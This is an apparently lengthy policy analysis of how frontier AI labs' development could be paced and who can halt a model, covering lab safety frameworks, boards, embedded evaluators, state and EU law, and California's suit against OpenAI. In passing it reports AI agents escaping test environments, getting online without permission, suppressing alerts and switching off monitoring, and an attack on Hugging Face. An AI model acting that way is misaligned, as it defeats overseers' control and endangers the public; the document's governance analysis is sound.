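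Comparing companies is also difficult, though this is easier to fix. Models process text in pieces called tokens, and Davidmanheim pointed out that Anthropic's models divide each word into more of them. Suppose one model predicts a word as a single token with a probability of 1/4, for a loss of 2 bits per token. Another splits the word into two tokens and gives each a probability of 1/2. It has predicted the word equally well, but its loss is 1 bit per token. Dividing the total loss by the number of characters instead of tokens would remove the difference. Each company also measures loss on its own code, so for now outsiders can compare only the slopes of the two companies' curves. Larsen and colleagues think a third party could fairly easily build a shared set of test material.

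Kaplan's evidence shows that a perplexity limit would be incomplete, but the limit could still slow AI a good deal. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov estimated how much, using models whose weights anyone can download. Among models with the same perplexity before further training, capability rose 52 percent as fast as it did at the open-weight frontier, with a plausible range of 35 to 75 percent. If the same held inside the leading labs, a perplexity limit would at most cut the speed of progress by about half. Ivanov was far from certain that it would hold, especially since labs under a limit would put much more effort into the methods still open to them. Larsen and colleagues raised the worse possibility that today's pretrained models may already be good enough for a lab to reach a superhuman AI researcher with later training alone, and that this AI could then build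 smarter ones despite the limit.

They still favored the proposal, though they preferred other ways of pacing. Their main worry was "overhang", progress that builds up unused while a limit is in force. A lab that discovers better training methods during a freeze can apply them all when it ends and quickly make up much of the lost time. Others could also steal the methods during the freeze. Almost every way of slowing AI has some version of this problem, including a waiting period, during which finished models go unused. Anyone measuring a delay should therefore do so at a later milestone, after the catch-up, as the AI Futures estimates do.

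Kaplan wanted labs to track three things besides loss: how capable a model is after all its training, how well it can evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. He suggested using these measures together with Amodei's waiting period. They would cover much of what loss doesn't measure. But a limit also needs a number at which a lab has to stop, and neither Kaplan nor Pachocki has proposed one.

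### Capping research or requiring proof of safety

Lifland prefers a law that caps the computing power companies may use for AI research, while Amodei prefers one that blocks models above certain capability thresholds until safeguards catch up. Altman and Brockman's proposal has much the same form as Amodei's. Under a rule like Amodei's, a company would have to present a safety case, which is a written argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use.

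A cap on the chips a lab uses for experiments would slow research from the first day, even if nobody could agree on how dangerous the latest model was. The exact effect is hard to state. If a lab had to halve the 100,000 chips it used for experiments, it would presumably drop its least promising experiments first, so progress would fall by less than half. If its methods then became twice as efficient in a year, 50,000 chips would do the work that 100,000 did before, so the cap would have to tighten over time to keep slowing research. A cap set as a share of a company's chips would be weaker still, because labs are buying many more chips.

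Someone would also have to decide which experiments counted. A lab could label work on a more capable model as safety research, much as an Anthropic team could describe its use of a new model as an improvement in reliability. Outsiders could start from Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which proposed reporting how the company divides its computing power among different uses and included a first snapshot. Anthropic also planned to let embedded evaluators monitor such figures. When a cap ended, though, a lab could move its chips straight back to capabilities research.

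The delay from a safety-case rule can't be estimated in advance. It is zero if the safeguards are ready and could last for years if they are not, which is appropriate if the purpose is to prevent harm. Unlike a cap, the rule also rewards a company for doing good safety work. But the length of the delay depends on how strict the judge is. Larsen and colleagues considered a safety case easier to game than perplexity because a safety case doesn't involve a concrete measurement.

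OpenAI's handling of Astra is the closest thing to a trial of such a rule, though OpenAI itself decided whether it had met the requirement. The requirement could have delayed the release by at most 25 days. A stricter reviewer might have taken longer to assess the same evidence, or refused to approve the release.

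## Finding who inside the company can say no

OpenAI's own people judged whether Astra's safeguards were good enough. A different answer was possible only if somebody inside the company had the authority to refuse. To find out whether anyone did, readers can check the company's documents for the threshold that would stop training or release, who decides that a model has reached it, who can overrule that decision, and who can rewrite the rule. The last is easy to overlook, but it matters because a chief executive who can change the rule can get around it without breaking it.

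The main documents are the safety frameworks: OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026). The table compares the first two, which describe the companies' decision-making in more detail.

| | OpenAI, version of April 2025 | Anthropic, version of July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| What halts development | A model reaches the Critical level | No threshold alone; Anthropic promises delays in two situations that depend on its competitors |
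| What blocks release | Insufficient safeguards on a High or Critical model | The same two situations |
| Who assesses the danger | The Safety Advisory Group | Staff experts, who draft a Risk Report |
| Who decides | The chief executive, or someone the chief executive names | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer |
| Who else has a say | The board can reverse a decision | The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve some Risk Reports |
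| Who changes the rules | The chief executive, after advice from the group | The board, after consulting the trust |

### OpenAI: the group advises and the chief executive decides

OpenAI's framework covers biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model at the High level needs sufficient safeguards before release. At the Critical level, OpenAI must also halt further development until it has "specified" safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. Specifying a safeguard only means writing down what it must do, but OpenAI would need more than that to restart, because another passage requires safeguards to sufficiently minimize the risk while development continues.

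The 2025 text gives pages of examples of safeguards for High models but none for Critical ones. OpenAI wrote that it expected to update the framework before any model became Critical. But OpenAI had not finished the rewrite that Axios reported in August 2026 when it first said that Astra might be Critical. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published four weeks after the company confirmed Astra's rating, argued that labs should have to document safety before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI was still working on the framework that would codify this requirement.

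The halt also depends on OpenAI itself finding that a model is Critical. In July, AI safety experts told Fortune (2026) that the models behind the Hugging Face attack might already have passed that level, but the framework did not require OpenAI to act on their opinion.

OpenAI's formal process starts with automated tests, whose scores the company compares with levels it set beforehand. The results go to the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI leaders. The group can decide whether a model has crossed a threshold or ask for deeper testing. It also reviews the safeguards, but can only make recommendations about them. The chief executive or a designated person makes the final decision and can accept whatever risk remains.

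Management appoints the group's members for one-year terms and chooses its chair. It can also act without the group, which has no power to "filibuster" under the framework. A member who objects to a release can therefore record the objection but cannot delay the release by refusing to agree.

By contrast, under the 30-minute rule that OpenAI introduced in August 2026 for the most serious security alerts, work stops when there is doubt. The rule gives on-call employees a stronger right to refuse than the Safety Advisory Group has, but only over a single run and only until the alarm is resolved.

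OpenAI has also changed who prepares the evidence. Its first framework, from December 2023, created a dedicated Preparedness team, according to *OpenAI Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, an entry in the AI policy database AGORA. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI disbanded the team at the end of July 2026. OpenAI denied this, according to an update to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026). Both sides agree that separate senior employees now handle biological and cyber risks, and OpenAI says they all report to its head of safety, Saachi Jain. The 2025 framework gave the team no vote, so the change did not affect who could stop a model, but it could affect how early somebody notices a danger that falls between two specialties.

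### Thresholds that move or arrive late

A company can also avoid a halt by removing the threshold. Under OpenAI's 2023 framework, development would have stopped if a model reached the Critical level for persuasion, meaning it could convince almost anyone to act on a belief they would normally reject. OpenAI dropped the persuasion category in 2025, so such a model would no longer trigger a halt. It explained that persuasion did not fit its definition of severe harm and that usage rules and action by society were better remedies. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, found this unconvincing and thought OpenAI still had a responsibility to act even if society did too.

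The self-improvement threshold has a different weakness. A model is Critical if it either works as a superhuman AI researcher or helps OpenAI make a generation's worth of progress in about four weeks, a fifth of the time it took in 2024, and keeps up that speed for several months. If "several" means three, OpenAI could produce about three new generations before the second test was met. The framework calls the second test a lagging indicator. The first test could trigger a halt sooner, but people will disagree much more about whether a model has passed it.

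Anthropic set its threshold for AI research much lower, at a doubling of the rate of progress, but has had trouble defining even that. In July 2026 it specified that the threshold would not be crossed if AI greatly sped up research while other factors slowed it down, leaving overall progress steady. Anthropic's reason was that the threshold should mark the start of runaway acceleration. But a lab in this position would already depend heavily on AI for its research, and progress could jump as soon as the other factors eased.

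### OpenAI's clause about rivals

Since April 2025, OpenAI's framework has allowed the company to lower its safeguards after a rival releases a High or Critical system without comparable ones. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this has happened. It must then judge that lowering its safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce the change publicly, and stay more protective than the rival.

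Suppose OpenAI normally requires a model to refuse 95 percent of dangerous biology requests, and a rival sells an equally capable model that refuses 50 percent. OpenAI could lower its requirement to 60 percent and still be more protective than the rival. Its reasoning is that an attacker would use the rival's model instead, so strict refusals would prevent little harm while blocking legitimate researchers.

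This argument is sensible for one company facing one rival. It works less well if every lab uses it, since attackers who can choose among several weakly protected models are more likely to find one that helps them. The clause's last condition limits the damage somewhat, because two labs that each promise to remain safer than the other cannot keep undercutting each other. Protection then falls only as far as a third lab pulls it down. But OpenAI judges for itself whether the overall risk has increased, and critics were already accusing it of trading safety for faster releases when it added the clause.

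The reasoning also fails for accidents inside a lab. If a rival's agents escape from their test environment, OpenAI's agents do not become less dangerous. Yet the clause applies to all safeguards in a category, including those that protect against a misaligned model.

According to a less noticeable passage, when the Safety Advisory Group judges whether safeguards are sufficient, it also considers the risk that other companies' models already create. The group might therefore accept weaker safeguards without OpenAI formally invoking the clause, and this passage does not require a public announcement.

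### What happened to Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic's first policy, published in September 2023, sorted models into AI Safety Levels, each with its own required protections. In a passage quoted by PC Gamer, the company wrote that this system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if their abilities outpaced its safety procedures. The second version, published in October 2024, kept the commitment not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards but loosened many of the details.

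Anthropic made some of those changes after failing to comply with its rules. In 2024 it disclosed that it had finished one round of tests three days after its three-month deadline. The new policy extended the deadline to six months, which Anthropic said would avoid rushed testing. In May 2025 Anthropic removed sophisticated insiders, such as a skilled employee trying to steal a model, from the threats its third security level had to withstand. Eight days later it applied that level for the first time, to Claude Opus 4. Anthropic published every change and had a plausible reason for each. But a rule puts little pressure on a company if it changes shortly before it applies or shortly after the company breaks it.

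On February 24, 2026, the policy's third version removed the general promise to pause. It separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The industry recommendations are more demanding, and Anthropic wrote that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". The company kept a promise to delay in two situations, which apply once it has a "highly capable" model, meaning one that crosses the threshold for AI research.

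| Situation once Anthropic has a highly capable model | What the policy requires |
|---|---|
| Clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one | Delay until Anthropic can strongly argue that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead |
| Strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can show that its own risk is contained | Delay until Anthropic's protections match theirs |
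| A close race in which at least one competitor has weak protections | No delay |

The third row is inferred from what the policy leaves out, and it is probably the closest to the industry's actual condition. The leading American labs are so close together that clear evidence of a safe lead is hard to obtain, and the second row applies only if every close competitor is careful. Anthropic therefore has no duty to delay in the kind of race its leaders most often warn about, though the policy allows it to, as the company clarified in April 2026. The July version adds that Anthropic would "strongly consider" a pause in other cases. Anthropic said in the autumn that its models had reached the research threshold, but that finding alone did not oblige it to stop anything.

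Anthropic justified the change as a response to a collective action problem. If a careful lab paused while careless ones continued, the careless labs would set the pace and the careful one would lose its ability to do useful safety research. Anthropic conceded in the policy that this situation had "not yet arisen". In a statement reported by Firstpost, it also cited "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation.

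The critics' best reply is that Anthropic already knew about competition when it made the promise in 2023. A promise to pause only matters when the company has a strong reason not to, and competition is the main one. One critic said Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company to the mast, like Ulysses sailing past the Sirens. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reported that many outsiders believed Anthropic had broken its commitments, and that some had concluded such commitments from any lab were worthless.

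Strictly speaking, Anthropic did not violate its policy, because it changed the policy through its own procedure. But that does not help anyone who relied on the promise. The policy did not instruct any outsider to hold Anthropic to the promise if the company later asked to be released from it.

The timing also looks bad, because Anthropic gave up the promise as its models were getting close to the abilities it was most worried about. The new version of the policy took effect on the day Anthropic's staff got an early version of Mythos Preview. Two weeks earlier, Anthropic had written that it was "becoming increasingly difficult" to rule out that its models had crossed the policy's threshold for AI research. This does not prove that the company removed the promise to clear the way for Mythos Preview, since the threshold required a written argument about the model's risks, and Anthropic had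 already begun publishing such reports voluntarily.

The new policy makes Anthropic easier to check, as embedded evaluators would, but leaves its chief executive about as free as before to continue development. Anthropic must publish a Risk Report every three to six months, explaining why it thinks the benefits of its models justify their dangers. It must share the full report with at least 200 employees, which makes it harder for a few executives to hide bad news. It must also hire an outside reviewer if a report covers a highly capable model and omits information that a safety researcher would need.

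Anthropic's process for changing its rules is stricter than OpenAI's. Amodei and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes, but the board has to approve them. The board approved changes often in 2026, when Anthropic issued five versions of the rules in less than five months. The officer is a weaker check because the job is inside management. Kaplan, who took it on in 2024, is a co-founder.

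### Google DeepMind: a committee with a veto over release

Google DeepMind's framework defines "critical capability levels", at which a model could cause severe harm without extra protection. According to ConductAtlas, a service that tracks changes to company policies, the main rule is that nobody may deploy a model broadly until an internal governance body has approved a documented safety case. In September 2025, the company extended such reviews to large internal deployments of models that could greatly speed up AI research (Google DeepMind, 2025). On paper, this body has more power than OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, which only gives advice on releases.

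The strength of that veto depends on who sits on the body and whether Google's executives can replace them. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an analysis of the framework's latest update, welcomed the update's early-warning levels and higher security standard. But it called the new governance section "thin" and found that the framework still relied on internal judgment, with little accountability to outsiders. The veto applies only to the use of finished models, so it does not stop a training run.

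Google DeepMind has published four versions of its safety rules since May 2024. Only the April 2026 version appeared without a press release, so anyone tracking the rules has to compare the documents themselves. Alphabet owns Google DeepMind, and Alphabet's founders control most of the shareholder votes. Alphabet has no foundation or trust with a duty to put safety before profit.

### The bodies above OpenAI's and Anthropic's managers

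OpenAI has a body that can say no, the OpenAI Foundation. This is OpenAI's original nonprofit, which took its current name in a restructuring in October 2025. It was left with about 26 percent of the business, while Microsoft held about 27 percent and employees and other investors held the rest. The foundation's power comes more from its right to appoint and remove the company's directors than from its shares. Before the restructuring, twelve former employees had argued in a court brief that the change would encourage OpenAI to cut more corners on safety.

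The foundation's Safety and Security Committee can halt the release of a model even if OpenAI's own thresholds would allow it. State officials wrote this power into the terms of the restructuring. At the time, every foundation director, including Altman, also sat on the company's board, except the committee's chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter. If the committee blocked a launch, most of its members would therefore be acting against a business they also helped run.

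The committee's power over training is less clear. The Preparedness Framework lets the committee review decisions and demand reports, and lets the board reverse a decision or "mandate a revised course of action", which could include stopping a training run. But OpenAI wrote this before the restructuring, when it had one main board, and the text does not specify which of the two boards now has that power. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a 2026 document meant to satisfy frontier AI laws, places the committee at the foundation but refers readers back to the older text for who decides.

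Anthropic's equivalent is the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a small group of trustees with no financial stake in the company. It holds a special class of stock that lets it elect directors, and Anthropic designed it to choose a majority of the board over time. The trust does not run the company or approve each model, so to stop a model it would normally have to work through the directors it had elected, who could overrule or replace Amodei.

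Anthropic's safety policy also gives the trust a few direct powers. Anthropic needs the trust's approval for a Risk Report if the company justifies going ahead largely on the grounds that rivals' models are already creating similar risks. A lab in a race would make that argument, but the trust's veto over it has two gaps. The policy does not specify who decides whether Anthropic relied on the argument enough to need approval. Risk Reports also do not accompany every release, so customers might have been using a model for weeks before the trustees refused to approve its report.

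The trust gained more powers in April 2026, after Anthropic had raised $30 billion by selling shares in February. It can now request an outside review and must approve the reviewers. But selling shares can still weaken the trust. When Anthropic described the trust in 2023, it disclosed that a large enough majority of shareholders could change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent, so the trustees' independence depends on enough shareholders wanting to keep it. Each sale brings in investors who have paid more for their shares and may have less patience with a delay.

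### November 2023: the test of formal power

The greatest power of OpenAI's board is to dismiss the chief executive, and it has done so once. On November 17, 2023, four of its six directors removed Altman, saying he was "not consistently candid in his communications". They were directors of the nonprofit that controlled OpenAI, had no duty to maximize investors' profits, and needed nobody else's consent. Microsoft, which had committed about $13 billion to the company, had no seat on the board and learned of the decision shortly before the public did.

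The board had the legal authority to dismiss Altman, but it risked losing most of the company's staff by doing so. By Monday, Microsoft had offered jobs to Altman and Brockman, and more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to follow them unless the directors resigned. Ilya Sutskever, who had voted for the dismissal, also signed. Many employees had money at stake too, because OpenAI had been preparing a sale of staff-owned shares that valued the company at about $86 billion. If the staff left, the board would control a company with almost no employees, and Microsoft would have both the people and a license to much of the technology.

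Late on Tuesday night, OpenAI announced an agreement for Altman's return. Three of the four directors who had removed him left the board.

The episode is an imperfect test of whether a board could stop a model. A law firm hired by the new board found in March 2024 that the dismissal arose from a breakdown in trust, not from concerns about product safety or the speed of development. The directors also explained the dismissal so vaguely that employees had little reason to side with them. A board that delayed one model for three months and published the test results behind its decision would be asking much less of employees than a board that removed their leader.

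Employees might also react differently now. In 2023 almost all of them sided with the chief executive, but many lab employees have since signed *Pacing the Frontier*, the July 2026 statement on controlling the speed of AI development. If many of OpenAI's researchers thought a model was dangerous, their threat to resign could strengthen a board that wanted to stop it. Investors would probably be harder to persuade, and a lab that needs many billions of dollars for chips cannot ignore them for long.

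A board also has to know what the company is planning before it can stop it. Helen Toner, one of the directors who voted to dismiss Altman, later said that the board had learned about the release of ChatGPT from Twitter. OpenAI now promises to brief its committee, and Anthropic promises to brief its trust. Managers still prepare most of what goes into those briefings, so the committee or the trust may need its own experts, or direct contact with embedded evaluators, to notice something that management has missed or played down.

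### No public case of a blocked model

There is no publicly documented case of OpenAI's board or safety committee, or Anthropic's trust, delaying a model against management's wishes. In November 2025 Kolter told the Associated Press that his committee could request delays until safeguards were in place, but he declined to say whether it had ever done so. In its accounts of its two training pauses in 2026, OpenAI does not say that the committee ordered either one. Amodei presented Anthropic's delays as the company's own decisions.

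The bodies may still have influence. A committee can send a safety report back with questions and delay a launch without a vote, and managers may drop a plan that they expect it to reject. But outsiders cannot tell such a committee from one that approves everything. OpenAI and Anthropic could publish how many release decisions each body reviewed in a year, how many it sent back, and how long the resulting delays lasted, without revealing anything about the models.

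## Finding who outside the company can hold it to its word

If nobody inside a frontier lab stops a model, somebody outside would have to. Several kinds of outsider now have some power over the labs, but they differ in what they can see, what they can make a company do and what happens to a company that ignores them.

| Outside check | What it can see | What it can compel | What follows a breach |
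|---|---|---|---|
| Embedded evaluators at Anthropic | Internal tools, records and staff | Nothing | A critical report, with redactions |
| California's SB 53 | Published frameworks, plus confidential incident reports and risk summaries | Disclosure, and obedience to the company's own framework | Up to $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Much the same | Much the same | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million for later violations |
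| EU rules for general-purpose models | Documents, and the model itself on request | Safer practices, or withdrawal from the EU market | Up to 3 percent of worldwide revenue, or €15 million if that is higher |
| Securities law | Whatever a lawsuit or investigation uncovers | Accurate statements to investors | Damages and fines |
| State consumer-protection law | Whatever a subpoena reaches | Changes ordered by a court | Penalties, repayments and surrendered profits |
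| White House Accord | Nothing by itself | Nothing | Embarrassment |

Nobody listed in the table has clear authority to stop a training run, though the European Commission can take a model off the market and a California judge might be able to order a lab to stop a dangerous kind of test.

### Evaluators inside Anthropic

Amodei promised in September that outside evaluators would get offices, access badges and company laptops, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). Within a week, Anthropic announced in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that the first evaluator would be Faculty, an AI business owned by the consulting firm Accenture. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years.

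On October 15, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) named two more evaluators: METR, which had begun to receive access like an employee's, and SecureBio, a biosecurity group. Anthropic was also in early talks with Hugging Face. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that METR sent six people, whose access resembles that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams.

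METR can publish its findings, and Anthropic cannot veto them. But Anthropic can require METR to remove sensitive information in agreed categories, and Anthropic decides what falls into them.

A METR investigation that began in August, before the embedded arrangement, shows how much that power matters. In August Anthropic reported publicly that AI was speeding up its research a great deal, though "not yet by a factor of 2". In a confidential version, it put its central estimate a little under two and considered a higher figure plausible, according to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026). METR calculated 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that Anthropic's July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early warning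 threshold. Outsiders could not have learned this from what Anthropic had published.

Readers cannot check most of METR's reasoning, however. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence that the evaluators had found most informative, though METR was free to disclose the removal. Sam McCandlish, by then Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, argued that the details could show other labs how to go faster. That concern is reasonable for someone who wants to control the pace of frontier development, but withholding the details also protects Anthropic's lead. Anthropic could also refuse individual requests, and METR neither asked for nor received the unreleased models to test for itself.

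METR published its review on November 5, 113 days after the date of the models it covered. For this threshold, the warning came too late to affect how Anthropic used those models. Evaluators who work on site all year should be quicker.

The funding is also awkward because, under Anthropic's own criteria, an evaluator should not depend on the company financially. Stanciuc (2026) pointed out in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Anthropic pays Accenture directly, and that Accenture is already the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Anthropic has conceded that pooled or government funding would be better, and that nobody has yet set standards for what embedded evaluators may see or must report. It set itself a December 15 deadline to propose how governments could help.

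### How far the comparison with bank supervisors goes

Amodei cited bank supervisors as a precedent. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, rejected the comparison. METR has about 35 employees, while Anthropic has thousands. METR refuses cash from the labs but accepts free use of their models for research, which is worth a lot of money. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have close friends at AI companies. Anthropic can also end the arrangement at any time.

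The last objection is the most serious. US law gives bank examiners access to a bank's records, and their agencies can order a bank to stop a practice, fine it or remove its executives. A banker who obstructs an examination can go to prison. METR's staff can ask Anthropic for a training schedule and, if Anthropic refuses, report the refusal. The objection about friendships is weaker now than when Gyges made it in September, because METR has since publicly disagreed with Anthropic about a threshold Anthropic cared about.

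Industry funding does not disqualify an examiner either. The federal agency that supervises national banks gets most of its money from fees on those banks, but a bank cannot stop paying because it dislikes the results. METR's reports are public, which gives it an advantage over bank examiners, whose reports are confidential. Even an examiner with both access and legal power can fail. After Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in 2023, the Federal Reserve's review found that its supervisors had noticed serious problems but had not forced the bank to fix them fast enough.

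Cotra (2026), who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, argued in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that the labs' claims about losing control of AI are too imprecise for anyone to confirm or disprove. An evaluator could check whether Anthropic really waits 14 days before using a new model for capabilities research, but not whether OpenAI is withholding scaling "as needed", since Pachocki never defined the need. Cotra would rather have evaluators gather new evidence about the danger and publish as much of it as they can, so that scientists outside the labs can judge it.

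Google, Meta and OpenAI, like Anthropic, have let evaluators look at private material. The review for METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covered all four companies and gave evaluators more access and editorial independence than earlier reviews had. The September commitment made such access continuous at one company.

### California's SB 53

SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. It covers companies that have used more than 10<sup>26</sup> calculations to train a model, and places its strictest requirements on those with more than $500 million in annual revenue. These larger companies must publish a safety framework, follow it, and explain any important change within 30 days. Every three months, or on another agreed schedule, they must also send the state a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. The summaries give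 the state a view of internal deployment, which outsiders otherwise hardly see, but they are confidential and written by the companies.

Companies must also report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. Losing control of a model counts as one only if somebody is killed or injured. A model deceiving its developer to get around controls can count without an injury, but only if the behavior shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe and did not occur in a test designed to provoke it. A lab could therefore argue that it did not have to report an attack like the one on Hugging Face, in which nobody was hurt.

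The law's most relevant provision for executives' statements bans any "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from a company's frontier models, or about how it manages that risk. The law also forbids the largest companies from misleading people about whether they follow their frameworks. A statement is exempt if it was made in good faith and was reasonable at the time. For example, Anthropic's "not yet by a factor of 2" would probably be legal because the company's private estimate was also below two, even if the public sentence sounded more confident than the private report.

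Only California's attorney general can enforce these rules, and a court can impose a penalty of at most $1 million per violation, which is less than the lowest estimate of what OpenAI spent on computing to investigate the July attack. The law's protection for whistleblowers may matter more. If employees who work on safety risks tell the authorities about a serious danger or a violation, the company may not punish them for it, so an employee in that role who knew that a publicized pause was fake would have a protected way to report it.

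The computing threshold is another weakness. According to McCandlish, as 机器之心 reported, most Claude models released in 2026 fell below it. Anthropic is still a frontier developer under the law if it has trained one model above the threshold, but the required reports on new frontier models and the ban on misleading statements about risk refer to models above it. California counts later reinforcement learning toward the computing total, which should put some of those models above the threshold.

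### New York and the European Union

New York's RAISE Act, as the legislature passed it in June 2025, would have barred companies from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated amendments that dropped this ban and brought the bill close to California's SB 53. The amended law, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, is stricter than SB 53 in places, with a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents and larger fines for repeat offenders.

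The EU's AI Act probably covers many of the models that fall below California's threshold, because it presumes that a model trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> calculations poses a systemic risk. The developer has to test such a model, reduce its risks, secure it and report serious incidents. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine companies that do not comply, and it can require them to restrict, withdraw or recall a model.

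Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Microsoft have also signed the EU's code of practice, which companies can use to show that they obey the AI Act. Meta refused to sign. Signatories agree to continue developing, selling or using a model only if its systemic risks are acceptable. This comes close to promising a regulator that they will pause, but each company writes its own criteria for acceptable risk. Because the Act mostly concerns models that companies put on the European market, lawyers disagree about how far it covers a model that stays inside a lab in San Francisco.

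### Can a regulator enforce a chief executive's promise?

None of these laws makes a public promise binding just because a chief executive made it. Their effect depends on the kind of statement.

The law treats three of Amodei's November statements differently. He wrote that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, which is a factual claim. California could seek a fine if the claim were false and a court saw it as being about how Anthropic manages catastrophic risk. He also described a 14-day waiting period, which Anthropic could drop without breaking any of these laws. If Anthropic put the same rule in the framework that SB 53 requires, ignoring the rule would be a violation until Anthropic amended the framework. Finally, he wrote, "If we ever came to believe differently, we would stop." No document could make that promise enforceable, because a prosecutor would have to prove what Anthropic's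 leaders believed.

The labs also choose which promises go into the enforceable document. In December 2025 Anthropic published a separate compliance framework for SB 53 and kept its Responsible Scaling Policy voluntary. OpenAI's compliance document is its Frontier Governance Framework. These compliance documents are the first place to check whether a promise has legal force.

### Investors as enforcers

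ABC News reported that in September Anthropic and OpenAI were both heading toward public share offerings, though OpenAI said it would not go public this year while it continued its safety work. Once a company is listed, its leaders' statements about safety are also statements to investors. The main federal rule against securities fraud also applies to private share sales, but a public company has many more shareholders who can sue.

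Courts treat three kinds of statement differently:

- Vague optimism, which lawyers call puffery, is rarely grounds for a lawsuit. Courts assume that no sensible investor buys shares because a company says it takes safety seriously.
- A forward-looking statement, such as a plan to start training in January, has strong protection under a 1995 law. A public company is usually safe if it labeled the statement as a forecast and gave meaningful warnings, or if nobody can prove that the speaker knew it was false. This protection does not cover statements made as part of an initial public offering.
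- A factual claim about the past or present can lead to liability if it is false and important to investors. "We have moved dozens of staff to safety work" belongs here.

Opinions are a partial exception. The Supreme Court held in 2015 that an honest opinion can mislead investors if the speaker leaves out facts about its basis that they would consider important. An executive who says "we believe our safeguards are sufficient" despite having a contrary report from the safety team could be liable.

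The strictest rules apply to the prospectus, the document a company gives investors before it sells them shares. If it contains an important false statement, investors can generally recover losses from the company without showing that anyone meant to deceive them. But companies write the risk section mainly to protect themselves, not to make promises about safety. A warning that Anthropic might delay products for safety reasons would help it defend a delay against angry shareholders, but would not help anyone force one. Still, a company cannot safely describe something as only a possibility if it has already happened. In 2023 a federal appeals court let a lawsuit against Facebook proceed partly because the company had presented misuse of user data as a hypothetical risk when it knew that misuse had already occurred.

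Securities law is limited here because it protects investors' money, and breaking a safety promise could make money. Suppose Anthropic promised a six-month pause, secretly kept training and released a better model early. Its shares might go up, and a shareholder with no loss would have nothing to sue over. The Securities and Exchange Commission can act without proving that investors lost money, but it would still have to show that the false statement mattered to them.

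Shareholders could also sue. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must weigh a stated public purpose against profit. Under Delaware law, investors who together hold $2 million of stock in a listed company of this kind can sue to enforce that duty. If Anthropic goes public, $2 million will be a tiny stake, so an activist group could plausibly buy one. The suit would be hard to win, because the law protects directors who made an informed and disinterested decision, even if they gave safety less weight than the plaintiffs wanted.

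### California's suit against OpenAI

On November 16, 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued the OpenAI Foundation and the company it controls. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reported that the suit relies on public nuisance law and the state's Unfair Competition Law, which bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. Bonta accuses OpenAI of building and testing dangerous models without adequate safeguards and of misleading the public about it. *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (Huo, 2026) quotes him calling the Hugging Face attack "entirely foreseeable".

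OpenAI's own account gives the foreseeability claim some support, since a team there had seen agents getting online without permission in May. The deception claim depends more on evidence that the public has not seen. According to Xinhua, the complaint alleges that OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 cases of agents escaping its control in tests, while the public had heard of only 27. OpenAI may have an innocent explanation, for example that the longer list includes trivial cases. Still, the state has the power to demand documents, unlike METR. It served OpenAI with a subpoena on September 30, and 47 days later it had a number that nobody outside the company had published.

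OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem every major lab has found. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that the company's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, pointed to the technical and independent reports it has published since July. Bonta had used some of those reports against OpenAI, including its disclosure that agents inside the company could suppress alerts and switch off monitoring. If disclosing failures mostly leads to lawsuits, labs will disclose less, which is a good argument for making incident reports mandatory.

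The fines are hard to predict because they depend on how a court counts violations. The law allows $2,500 per violation for each defendant. If a court counted each of the 53 or so undisclosed incidents as one violation by both defendants, the total would be about $265,000. If it instead counted each misleading message, or each person who received one, 100,000 violations would come to $250 million per defendant. California courts have used the second approach before, and Johnson & Johnson had to pay $302 million over its marketing of pelvic mesh implants. The state also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged violations.

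A court order could affect OpenAI more than a fine would. Bonta is asking a judge to make OpenAI stop the practices and remove the danger to the public. Depending on its wording, such an order could set conditions for testing models, and OpenAI's leaders could not lift it themselves. It would be the first governance limit a court has placed on OpenAI's research. So far, though, Bonta has only made allegations, and the case could take years.

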